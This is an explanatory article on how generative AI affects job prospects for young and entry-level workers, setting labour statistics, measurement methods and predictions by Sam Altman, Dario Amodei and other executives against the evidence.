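# Will AI bring young workers a golden age? Sam Altman's predictions, expert forecasts and the evidence

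## The job market for young workers and how AI's effect on it is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code and images on request, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and technology executives have argued about how generative AI affects people looking for a first job. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called young people starting out now lucky. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (cited in Fairlie and Wu, 2026, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*). *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a study of payroll data by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), finds no general loss of jobs, but it does find that employment of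 young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of other young workers. Most of the research concerns the United States, and so do the figures below.

### Unemployment in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, and 7.5% among people aged 20 to 24, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026). The bureau's *Unemployment Rate* series put the rate for people aged 16 to 24 at 9.3%. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York separately tracks recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was 5.2% in the third quarter, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) on the news site FingerLakes1.com.

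| Group | Unemployment rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16 and over | 4.1% | October 2026 |
| Aged 25 and over | 3.4% | October 2026 |
| Aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree or more | 2.6% | October 2026 |
| Aged 20 to 24 | 7.5% | October 2026 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 9.3% | October 2026 |
| Aged 16 to 19 | 13.9% | October 2026 |
| Recent graduates aged 22 to 27 | 5.2% | July to September 2026 |

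Young people have higher unemployment than older people in good years and bad, because more of them are entering the job market or changing jobs. The gap between 7.5% and 3.4% is therefore weak evidence about AI. Recent graduates now also have a higher rate than the workforce as a whole, which is more telling. Poleg's *Graduate unemployment* charts this comparison using New York Fed data. The rate for recent graduates rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, so even after the latest improvement it is higher than before the pandemic.

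A single month's unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 is not very reliable, because the survey covers about 60,000 households and only a small share of them include anyone that age. The rate rose from 7.1% in August to 8.0% in September, then fell to 7.5% in October.

### Whom the unemployment rate leaves out

To count as unemployed, a person must have done no paid work in the survey week, be available for work, and have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. People waiting to be recalled from a layoff need not have looked. Anyone else who stops looking is no longer counted as unemployed, which can make a weak market look stronger. This may have happened in November 2026, when the overall rate slipped to 4.0% although employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment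 Rate Dropped to 4%*. Both changes are well within the surveys' margins of error.

Young people who leave the labour force most often do so to study. Poleg notes that the New York Fed's graduate series excludes people enrolled in school. Suppose 100 recent graduates are working or looking for work, and six of them are unemployed. If two of the six stop looking and start a master's degree, the unemployment rate falls from 6% to about 4%, even though nobody has found a job.

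Others want work but have not begun to search, perhaps because they are moving house or have just finished their exams. In October, 6.0 million people of all ages nationwide said they wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployed. Fairlie and Wu count such people among graduates aged 22 to 25 as "sidelined unemployed", which raises the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points.

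Official statistics count a law graduate who pours coffee for a few hours a week as employed, along with other graduates who take whatever job they can get. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* captures some of this with an underemployment rate, the share of graduates in occupations that typically do not require a degree. It classifies an occupation as requiring a degree if at least half the people working in it say a bachelor's degree is necessary. From the first quarter of 2026 to the third, underemployment among recent graduates rose from 41.5% to 42.5%, while their unemployment fell from 5.7% to 5.2%. Graduates taking jobs that do not require a degree would produce that combination, but the two averages cannot prove that this happened.

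The underemployment rate for recent graduates is above 40%, but it has risen only slightly in three years, according to *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank in Washington. The high rate is therefore not good evidence that AI has caused a crisis. The New York Fed also cautions that many of the jobs underemployed graduates hold are neither unskilled nor badly paid, and that some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on.

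### How many firms and employees use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a quarter to more than two thirds, depending on who answers and what counts as use. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6% said yes in the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025.

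Most American businesses are very small, so the share of firms that use AI understates the share of workers employed at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) drew averages from the same survey showing that the share among firms with 250 or more employees had reached 40.7% by early October.

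Other sources give much higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September. That figure comes from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, so it covers only Ramp's customers and leaves out free tools. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Among US employees, the polling company Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The weekly and daily figures seem more useful for questions about jobs, since occasional use is unlikely to change whom a firm hires.

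Trends in measured AI use need as much care as levels, because the Census Bureau has changed its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the bureau then widened the question to any business function, and measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison asks whether this will alter the answers.

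Firms that have adopted AI often make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions. Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% did so for only a small number of tasks, according to a summary of the Census survey on the National Academies website. The Census Bureau has also asked firms how AI affected their total employment over six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to *AI and Employment* by the economist Tabarrok (2026). Those answers are evidence against a large overall effect so far. They are much less informative about beginners, because a firm that hires two experienced people instead of two graduates would report no change.

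### From a list of tasks to an exposure score

An entry-level job is open to people with little or no experience. Payroll records rarely show how much experience a job requires, so researchers use the worker's age, often 22 to 25, or the seniority of the job title. Both are rough measures. Age, for example, can count a 24-year-old electrician with six years in the trade as entry-level and miss a 40-year-old beginner who is retraining as a programmer.

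AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. The charts by Brynjolfsson and colleagues use scores from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, a team mostly from OpenAI. The team started with O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task gets 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0 if AI would not help enough, and, in a widely used version of the score, one half if the saving depends on extra software built around the model. The occupation's score is essentially the average over its tasks.

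Customer service representatives make a convenient example. The task list here is a shortened one, and the ratings are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Task | Could AI halve the time? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a written question about a product | Yes, a chatbot alone | 1 |
| Write up a record of the conversation | Yes, a chatbot alone | 1 |
| Look up an account and work out a charge | Yes, if connected to the billing system | 0.5 |
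| Check that a promised correction went through | Yes, if connected to the billing system | 0.5 |
| Inspect a faulty item brought to the counter | No | 0 |

The points add up to 3, and dividing by the five tasks gives a score of 0.6. Researchers score hundreds of occupations this way, rank them from least to most exposed, and usually split the ranking into five groups, called exposure quintiles.

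The method has weaknesses. A simple average gives a task that fills half the day the same weight as one that takes ten minutes. The ratings also date from 2023, before AI systems could do long pieces of work on their own, so they probably understate what AI can do now. Most importantly, exposure scores measure what is possible, not whether any employer has replaced workers.

A score of 0.6 is compatible with two quite different workplaces. In one, a chatbot answers customers and no representative reads their messages. This is automating use, in which AI does a task in place of a person. In the other, the same chatbot drafts a reply that the representative corrects and sends, which is complementary use (augmentation in some sources). The two uses may have opposite effects on a beginner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also sort occupations by how people use AI in them, and they find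 the declines in occupations where the use is mainly automating.

### The need for a comparison group

Nobody can observe the labour market of 2026 as it would have been without AI, so researchers look for a group of workers whom AI should have affected less and use that group's experience to estimate how the others would have fared without it. Comparing 2026 with 2019 or 2022 would not isolate AI's effect, because a pandemic and a steep rise in interest rates also fall in that period, and employers have since cut back hiring across industries. In another part of *Class of 2026*, EPI considers this cutback the main problem for new graduates.

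The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences. Say unemployment rises from 5% to 7% among recent graduates and from 2% to 3% among older ones. Subtracting the older group's one-point rise from the younger group's two-point rise leaves one point, which is the estimated effect of whatever affected only recent graduates. Attributing that point to AI assumes that the two rates would have risen equally without it. Researchers cannot test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two rates were already diverging before AI arrived. Economists call this a pre-trend, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge some pre-trends in their data.

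The estimated effect of AI depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. Fairlie and Wu compare recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. The first comparison removes shocks common to everyone with a degree, but a hiring freeze, which hurts newcomers most, could still be mistaken for an effect of AI. The second largely deals with that problem because young people without degrees face the freeze too, but a slump confined to the industries that hire graduates could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young workers in occupations exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Technology firms employ many exposed workers and may have been shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI, so they repeat the analysis without those firms and still find a gap between the two groups.

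Unemployment among young graduates is also seasonal. It runs nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, as each new class starts looking for work. Comparing the summer of 2026 with the spring would show a surge, as it would have in earlier years, so Fairlie and Wu compare that summer with previous summers.

A harder problem is that AI may also affect employment in the less exposed occupations used for comparison. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a nursery, employment falls by one in an exposed occupation and rises by one in a less exposed one. The gap between them widens by two, although the same number of people are in work. Spending on AI can also create jobs that AI can hardly do. Rainey credits this spending with helping manufacturing to add 13,000 jobs in November.

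### Relative and absolute decline

Many findings on young workers are relative. They show how far young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI is below what it would be if it had grown as fast as the same age group's employment in less exposed occupations. This gap can be called the kept-pace shortfall. The same shortfall can result from very different changes in employment. For example, 100 young people might start in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones, with two possible outcomes a few years later.

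| | Exposed | Less exposed | Kept-pace shortfall | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Outcome A | 80 | 100 | 20% | 20 fewer |
| Outcome B | 100 | 125 | 20% | 25 more |

In outcome A, exposed occupations have lost a fifth of their young workers, while in outcome B they have lost none, but employment of young workers has grown rapidly in other occupations.

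The best-known real figure lies about midway between these cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the shortfall for workers aged 22 to 25 at about 19% in June 2026. Since November 2022, employment at that age had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the first now had 89 and the second had 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. The 19% is the gap between the two groups, so reading it as the share of the more exposed jobs that disappeared overstates the actual fall by more than two thirds.

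## What Sam Altman and other AI company leaders have predicted

AI executives who forecast young workers' prospects rarely say whether they expect jobs to disappear or only to grow more slowly than other jobs. They also switch between talking about tasks, jobs and unemployment, sometimes within a single answer. Altman has changed his mind on one important point since 2025, so the date of each remark matters. The phrase "golden age" paraphrases his view. In August 2025 he told an interviewer that this was probably "the most exciting time to be starting out one's career, maybe ever", as Coacci reported in *While AI wipes out entry-level roles, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says* (2025).

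### Altman's statements from June 2025 to October 2026

In June 2025, on a panel with Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the data company Snowflake, Altman compared AI agents to "an intern that can work for a couple of hours". Agents carry out a task in several steps with the help of other software. Altman said they would at some point be more like an experienced software engineer who can work for a couple of days. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2025) concluded that agents could now effectively do the same work as entry-level employees, which goes further than what Altman said. An intern who can work alone for a couple of hours still needs somebody to choose the task and check the result. Altman also bet that in 2026 agents would, in a few limited cases, help people discover new knowledge. That prediction was right, most obviously in mathematics.

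Altman's best-known lines about young people come from two podcast interviews that August. He told the video journalist Cleo Abram that if he were 22 and graduating he "would feel like the luckiest kid in all of history". In the same conversation he said that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history*). He also acknowledged the forecast that AI would replace half of the entry-level white-collar workforce within five years, but said that young people adapt best to such changes and that he worried more about the 62-year-old "that doesn't want to go retrain or reskill".

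The prediction about space comes from the same interview. Fore (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman says in 10 years’ time college graduates*, quotes him as saying that a student graduating in 2035 could well be leaving to explore the solar system, in "some completely new, exciting, super well-paid, super interesting job". Altman hedged heavily, wondering whether such a person would go to college at all and calling the world ten years ahead "very hard to imagine at this point". The prediction is probably best read as an illustration of how strange future jobs may be. It also has little to do with anyone now looking for work, since a typical graduate of 2035 was about 12 years old when he said it.

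Altman told the Indian podcaster Nikhil Kamath that a 25-year-old in Mumbai today can probably achieve more than anyone of that age ever could before, Coacci reports. He compared AI with the computers he grew up with and said that people are now "limited only by the quality and creativity of their ideas". Both remarks are about what young people can do, not whether employers will pay them to do it.

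Altman sounded less cheerful on 11 March 2026, at an infrastructure summit held in Washington by the investment company BlackRock. He said that capitalism had always depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the type of chip on which AI runs. He had no remedy to offer and doubted that anyone else did. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his warning that "the next few years are going to be a painful adjustment", although he had said in December that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer".

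The point about GPUs concerns pay as much as the number of jobs. Employees can ask for more money because their employer would struggle without them, and they lose some of that power if the employer can buy the same work from a data centre. Beginners already have the least bargaining power. Altman also described start-ups that choose to spend money on computing instead of hiring. In India he had come across founders attempting "zero person" companies, in which AI writes the software, does the legal work and answers customers. But he said nearly all companies that lay people off now blame AI, whether or not it is the cause.

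On 26 May 2026, Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference by video that he had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he said, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026). He said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since launching ChatGPT but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic consequences. He no longer expected the kind of "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about, though he allowed that one could still happen. He cited no employment figures.

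If Altman was already expecting AI to eliminate many entry-level jobs when he called 22-year-olds lucky, he must have been thinking of what they could do without those jobs.

In August 2026 he gave another explanation for why the expected job losses had not appeared. "The economy just has so much inertia," he told the podcaster David Senra, adding that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that he is grateful for the delay because he thinks it will make the transition smoother. In a longer Chinese version of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he says that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he thought new competitors would quickly overturn much of the software industry. Instead, customers kept buying from the same companies and wanted to use their tools in the same way.

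Altman cited himself as an example of this inertia. He has Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and computer work, but he still clicks through his email, copies text from one messaging app to another and keeps a to-do list, much as he did 20 years ago. He mostly blamed the products. He said AI is where smartphones were before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had combined it in a way that changed people's habits.

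Most recently, at Stanford's Graduate School of Business in October 2026, Altman said that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, although more slowly than many expect. He advised the students that "you want to start your career at a time of the greatest change", because the playing field is then most open. He was disappointed that MBA students, in his experience, always want to do whatever was fashionable five years earlier, and he would rather they started something new. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, applies this disappointment to a whole generation.

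Stanford MBA students are not typical young workers, and Altman limited his claim further, to people with "high potential, drive, ideas" and new skills. He said they "tend to do relatively well when the ground is shaking the most". People can do relatively well in a shrinking market, so his claim could be true even if most beginners were worse off than they would have been without AI.

### The testable claims in Altman's view

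These remarks contain five claims that evidence could support or undermine: young people adapt best, one person can now do what used to take a team, new firms will multiply, new and well-paid jobs will appear, and there will be no jobs apocalypse. The claims are largely independent, since new firms could, for instance, multiply without hiring anybody.

Altman says little about why the young should adapt best, but his own struggle with Codex suggests that habits are one reason, since he has two decades of them to unlearn and a graduate has far fewer. He has also said, while calling it a gross oversimplification, that older people use ChatGPT in place of Google and college students use it as an operating system. If that is right, young workers will find valuable uses for AI sooner than their managers do.

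This argument is about workers, but employers decide whom to hire. A 22-year-old who is excellent with AI still needs a job offer, while the 62-year-old in Altman's comparison may already have a job and decades of knowledge about the business. The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that young people learn new tools faster, change occupations more readily or recover better from losing a job, and testing each of these would require different data.

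In his boldest version of the second claim, Altman says it is "probably possible now" for one person to start a company that becomes worth more than a billion dollars, with a product that would once have taken hundreds of people to build. A single such company would prove him right, but it would be almost no evidence of how ordinary graduates will fare. The broader idea that AI lets individuals do far more on their own matters much more.

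Two young OpenAI employees, Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, have made the fullest case for it. They wrote two essays in October 2026 for *Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's blog on the economic future, and stress that the views are their own and not the company's. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 published a translation of the earlier essay, *The eternal complement*, in *OpenAI员工长文*. *The eternal complement* starts from the premise that ideas and the ability to carry them out are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Galileo could build his telescope with a few dozen people, but the James Webb Space Telescope took more than 300 organisations in 14 countries. People with good ideas have therefore long needed an institution behind them, and most never got one. Few ambitious film directors are given $200 million to make a film, and many game designers spend their careers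 carrying out somebody else's ideas.

AI reduces the time and money needed to carry out an idea. It can write the code, search the literature of an unfamiliar field and turn a sketch into a working prototype. The essay argues that taste, meaning the judgement of what is worth doing, then becomes scarce. This is a strong argument for a talented young person without money or connections, who might once have spent ten years earning the right to try an idea and may now need a few weeks and a subscription.

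The argument is less encouraging for beginners in general. If one person can do the work of a team, others will lose their places on it, quite possibly the junior members who carried out the ideas. People also often acquire taste by doing routine work first. The essay also predicts that the advantage will change. Once AI produces good ideas in large numbers, laboratories, factories and power supplies could become the bottleneck again. The essay still includes a role for human curiosity and the variety of human minds, but it does not predict how many people would earn a living from either.

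If AI lowers the cost of carrying out an idea, more people should be able to start companies. In the Senra interview Altman predicted an unprecedented boom in small businesses, and at Stanford he said that many companies built on OpenAI's technology would become much bigger than OpenAI. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. Most were working on businesses outside technology, such as consulting practices, online shops, beauty businesses and restaurants. AI presumably gave them some of the help that a larger firm gets from its back office.

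The four million include people who were only planning a business and people who already had one, so the figure does not measure new firms. Americans did file a record number of applications to start businesses in 2025, as Fore notes, but many applications never lead to a firm with employees. OpenAI also calls AI the first hire in its report's title, and if new firms do use AI that way, their first hire will not be a young person. More firms will mean more entry-level jobs only if enough of them grow large enough to need staff, and the "zero person" companies that Altman described in March are an attempt to avoid needing staff.

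### Promotion without a bottom rung

Altman bases his prediction of new, well-paid jobs largely on history. He believes people have always found new things to do and that society has proved "quite resilient". In the Senra interview, he added that some businesses with almost no connection to AI may become more valuable as it improves, because customers will want sport, human contact and experiences without technology.

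*The future of the firm*, the later of Asirvatham and Mokski's two essays, describes a more detailed mechanism. Both began managing teams of AI agents at OpenAI at 24. *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, sets out their three scenarios for where AI might enter a company.

In "the Promoting", AI works under every employee. At first each person has an agent or two that draft reports and answer messages and need as much supervision as an intern. As the models improve, the agents coordinate among themselves, and the employee's role becomes something like that of a small company's board. The essay's example is an invented accountant, Jace, whose agents do the spreadsheets while he does roughly what his boss did a few years earlier. His team has not shrunk, because other departments have also become more productive and need more accounting, and the executives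 do not understand financial data well enough to direct the agents themselves.

On this view, people automate the work they used to do and move on to higher-level work. If AI can do 90% of a job, that could mean that only a tenth of the job is left, or that the same person can now take on a goal ten times as large. Asirvatham and Mokski say the second outcome requires that people still add something of value to production and that consumers want the extra output.

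Jobs depend heavily on how much more consumers buy when prices fall. Suppose ten accountants handle 100 clients and AI takes over 90% of the work on each. The same ten could then handle 1,000. If lower prices raise the number of clients to 1,000, all ten keep their jobs and may well earn more. If the number rises only to 300, three accountants are enough, and if it stays at 100, only one is needed. Asirvatham and Mokski acknowledge that where demand falls short, either the number of workers or their hours will fall.

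Even if demand grows enough, the scenario creates a problem for beginners. Agents would do the work that the newest employees used to do, so everybody would start as a manager. Jace is valuable because he already knows accounting, which he presumably learned by doing the spreadsheets himself. Someone who graduates after the change would have to learn it another way, or persuade an employer that it no longer matters. Asirvatham and Mokski managed this at 24, but OpenAI can choose among exceptional applicants and has a strong incentive to try out its own agents.

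Their other scenarios offer young workers less. In "the Interleaving", a manager adds whole AI teams alongside the human ones. The company may employ fewer people, though those who remain have broader jobs. In "the Layering", AI gathers information from staff for executives and passes instructions back down, which makes decisions more centralised. They expect a bit of all three scenarios. Overall, they think employees will gain more say over their work and the economy will have more small firms, along with some gigantic holding companies run on AI.

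### Why the job losses have not come

Altman has given two reasons for thinking there will be no jobs apocalypse. In May 2026 he said that work has a "human part" that AI cannot replace. He had let an AI answer his messages, openly signed as Sam's AI, but went back to writing some replies himself because he found that people care about dealing with a person. In August he cited inertia. If customers and colleagues insist on dealing with people, jobs that depend on personal contact may be safe permanently. But job losses would only be delayed if firms are just slow to change, and someone who starts a career in 2026 could face them at 30.

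The story about messages is also a rather special case, because people who write to the chief executive of OpenAI want an answer from him in particular. It is much less clear that anyone minds whether a first-year analyst or a machine compiled the figures in an appendix. The preference for dealing with a human seems more likely to protect the jobs of nurses, teachers and salespeople than the junior office jobs at issue here.

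*The future of the firm* gives a reason why inertia may not last either. Narrow AI tools spread slowly because each employee has to learn how to use them. An AI that can run a whole team or department is harder to build, but an executive can bring it in much as they would hire new staff, and it learns how the company works. If Asirvatham and Mokski are right, better agents will remove some of the inertia that Altman is grateful for, and the past three years will be a poor guide to the next three.

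Altman has not said what would count as an apocalypse. Unemployment of 10% presumably would, but it might not be enough for graduates to wait two years for their first job while most people keep theirs. That outcome would still contradict almost everything else he has said about young workers.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei was far more specific in a 2025 interview with the news site Axios. He said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and that unemployment could rise to between 10% and 20%, as Fore reported that June. The rate was then about 4%. Researchers at Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the next decade would be "pretty terrible" for people as AI automates desk jobs.

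Amodei said only that this "could" happen, so he might defend the warning even if it did not come true. One part of the forecast could also come true without the other. Unemployment would rise by six percentage points if it went from 4% to 10%, and by 16 if it went to 20%. If the loss of half of entry-level office jobs were the only cause, and everyone affected kept looking for work without finding any, those jobs would now have to make up between 12% and 32% of the labour force. The higher figure is hard to believe. Unemployment would therefore reach 20% only if AI also displaced many experienced workers, or if people who lost their incomes cut their spending enough to put others out of work.

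Companies can also eliminate entry-level jobs without dismissing anybody, by not replacing the juniors they promote. Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear this way with little change in the national unemployment rate, if enough graduates went back to university or settled for café work.

Some of the best support for Amodei's warning comes from OpenAI. Its paper on the workforce (OpenAI, 2025) describes GDPval, a test that its researchers built from real professional tasks such as writing a legal brief or doing market research. GPT-5-generation models matched or exceeded human professionals on about half of the tasks and took minutes where people took hours. The paper adds that the effects of AI may already be visible in the labour market. In another policy document, described in TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*, the company warns that jobs and wealth are at risk,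 suggests that governments may have to tax workers less and capital more, and proposes trials of a 32-hour week at full pay.

A good result on GDPval does not show that AI can replace half of professional jobs. The test provides a defined task and the materials for it, whereas in an office, defining the task and gathering the materials are often a large part of the work. But supervisors often define tasks for beginners, so junior jobs resemble the test more than senior ones do. Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's chief economic opportunity officer, says that AI threatens the kinds of job that have served as stepping stones for young workers, and that the erosion, so far most visible in technology, will spread to finance, travel, food and professional services, according to Coacci.

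### Where Altman and Amodei disagree

The two men disagree less than their best-known quotes suggest. Both think AI can do much of what junior office workers do and will improve quickly. Altman said in 2025 that whole classes of jobs would vanish, and he had expected more entry-level job losses by May 2026 than there were. He also doesn't promise that the next few years will be easy.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from Amodei and Altman discussing different things. Amodei is counting jobs, while Altman is mostly describing what an ambitious person can achieve. In a hypothetical group of 100 graduates, all would have found office jobs without AI. With AI, 50 find one, ten start successful companies, and 40 end up in jobs that don't require a degree. Amodei could fairly say that half of the office jobs had disappeared, and Altman could point to ten founders who had done things that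 no earlier generation could. A graduate deciding whether to feel lucky would want to know the chances of being one of the ten, which Altman has never estimated.

Their predictions also cover different years. Amodei's warning runs to about 2030, while Altman expects the well-paid new jobs around 2035. Both would be right if young workers had a bad decade and those who started after them had a good one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects a similar sequence for the whole economy. According to Lichtenberg, he told Fortune in early 2026 that AI would bring a "kind of new renaissance" after a ten-year shakeout.

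AI company leaders disagree mainly over whether mass unemployment is a serious prospect within a few years. Altman now thinks it is not, and he argues that the AI industry has frightened people by warning of huge job losses without explaining the benefits or how to limit the harm. He also calls the usual promise of a basic income from a handful of companies that control AI "anti-human", because he thinks people want freedom and a say in their own future. That may be a good reason to hope for a different outcome, but it is not evidence about whether the jobs will survive.

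The two men run competing companies, and each stands to gain if people believe his predictions. When Altman spoke in May, OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing.

### Other executives and employers

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of its money from AI chips, is closer to Altman. In May 2025 he told a conference that people will not lose their jobs to an AI but "to someone who uses AI". Commentators often repeat this as reassurance, but if one employee with AI can replace three without it, two jobs are still lost. The advice to learn the tools may be excellent for any one graduate without helping graduates as a group, because the advantage disappears once they have all learned them.

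Huang has also told Abram that he is surrounded by thousands of people who do their work far better than he could, and that this has never made him feel unnecessary. The analogy implies that human workers need not fear brilliant machines. It works for someone who directs such colleagues and owns part of what they produce, but most beginners are in the colleagues' position.

Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, thinks higher productivity could create jobs, but he expects some "dislocation" for entry-level graduates. He has also suggested that people may end up working only two or three days a week. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, does not expect massive job losses, though she regards anxiety about them as natural. The investor Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, thinks companies started in the last two years have an advantage over older ones because they have used AI from the beginning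 and have no old methods to replace.

Employers' actions may be more informative than AI executives' predictions. Claims Journal reports that by May 2026 HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had all announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs. The Commonwealth Bank hosted the conference at which Altman played down the danger. The announcements do not show how many of the jobs were entry-level. Altman also suspects that companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs, and that could be true of these four.

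Some company policies can affect junior hiring without mentioning it. In his interview with Altman, Senra recalled that Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, wrote to his staff a year or two ago insisting that they first consider whether AI can solve a problem. Each problem that AI solves gives the company one less reason to hire a junior employee, and hiring can fall this way without any layoffs to report. Altman praised Lütke as usually six to eight months ahead of other chief executives. If Altman is right, other large companies will have adopted similar rules by now, or soon will.

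Altman has attached dates to few of his predictions, and none of the dated ones gives a number of jobs.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | May 2025 | Workers will lose their jobs to people who use AI | None | Jobs |
| Amodei | By June 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | About 2030 | Jobs |
| Amodei | By June 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10% to 20% | About 2030 | Unemployment |
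| Altman | June 2025 | AI works like an intern for a few hours, and later like an experienced engineer for days | "At some point" | Tasks |
| Altman | August 2025 | Young people will adapt best | None | Jobs |
| Altman | August 2025 | One person can build a company worth over a billion dollars | "Probably possible now" | Tasks |
| Altman | August 2025 | Graduates could have new, very well-paid jobs, perhaps in space | 2035 | Jobs |
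| Raman | By August 2025 | The erosion of entry-level tasks will spread beyond technology | None | Tasks |
| Hassabis | Early 2026 | A shakeout will precede a "new renaissance" | About 2036 | Not specified |
| Altman | March 2026 | Data centres will hold more cognitive capacity than humanity | Possibly late 2028 | Tasks |
| Altman | March 2026 | There will be a painful adjustment | "The next few years" | Jobs |
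| Altman | May 2026 | There will be no "jobs apocalypse" | None | Jobs |
| Altman | August 2026 | Small businesses will boom as never before | None | Jobs, indirectly |
| Altman | October 2026 | AI will handle "wide swaths" of current jobs as people do them today | None, but slower than many expect | Tasks and jobs |

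## Theory and experiments on whether AI replaces beginners or helps them

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A junior accountant enters invoices, reconciles accounts, chases colleagues for receipts and explains odd figures to a manager. AI might take over the first two tasks. If the firm mainly values the explanations, the accountant has more time for them and is worth more, but if entering invoices was most of the job, the firm may no longer need the accountant.

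AI's effect on jobs depends on which tasks it takes over as well as how many. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) summarise an argument by the economists Autor and Thompson that automating an occupation's easy tasks may reduce employment but raise pay, because the remaining work requires more expertise, while automating its expert tasks may lower pay. Beginners may struggle to enter an occupation that has lost its easy tasks, since those were the ones they could do, even as average pay rises. If AI takes over the hard tasks instead, more people can do the job, so beginners get in more easily but earn less.

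### How a productivity gain can create or destroy jobs

Asirvatham and Mokski's accountants keep their jobs if clients order enough extra work when accounting gets cheaper. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, *e*, the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by 1%. If productivity rises by *g* and prices fall by the same percentage, customers buy about *e* × *g* more, and the number of workers changes by roughly (*e* − 1) × *g*.

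| | Weak response, *e* = 0.5 | Strong response, *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +20% | +20% |
| Price | −20% | −20% |
| Quantity customers buy | +10% | +30% |
| Workers needed | −10% | +10% |

The formula is an approximation. When output per worker rises by 20%, the cost of each unit falls by only 16.7%, and the exact changes in employment are −8.7% and +9.5%.

The calculation assumes that wages are the firm's only cost and stay the same, that customers get the whole saving, and that nothing else changes demand. These assumptions affect the result more than the rounding does. If wages are only half the cost, a 20% productivity gain lowers the price by about 10%, and even the strong demand response leaves employment about 5% lower. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, customers have no reason to buy more, so any productivity gain reduces employment.

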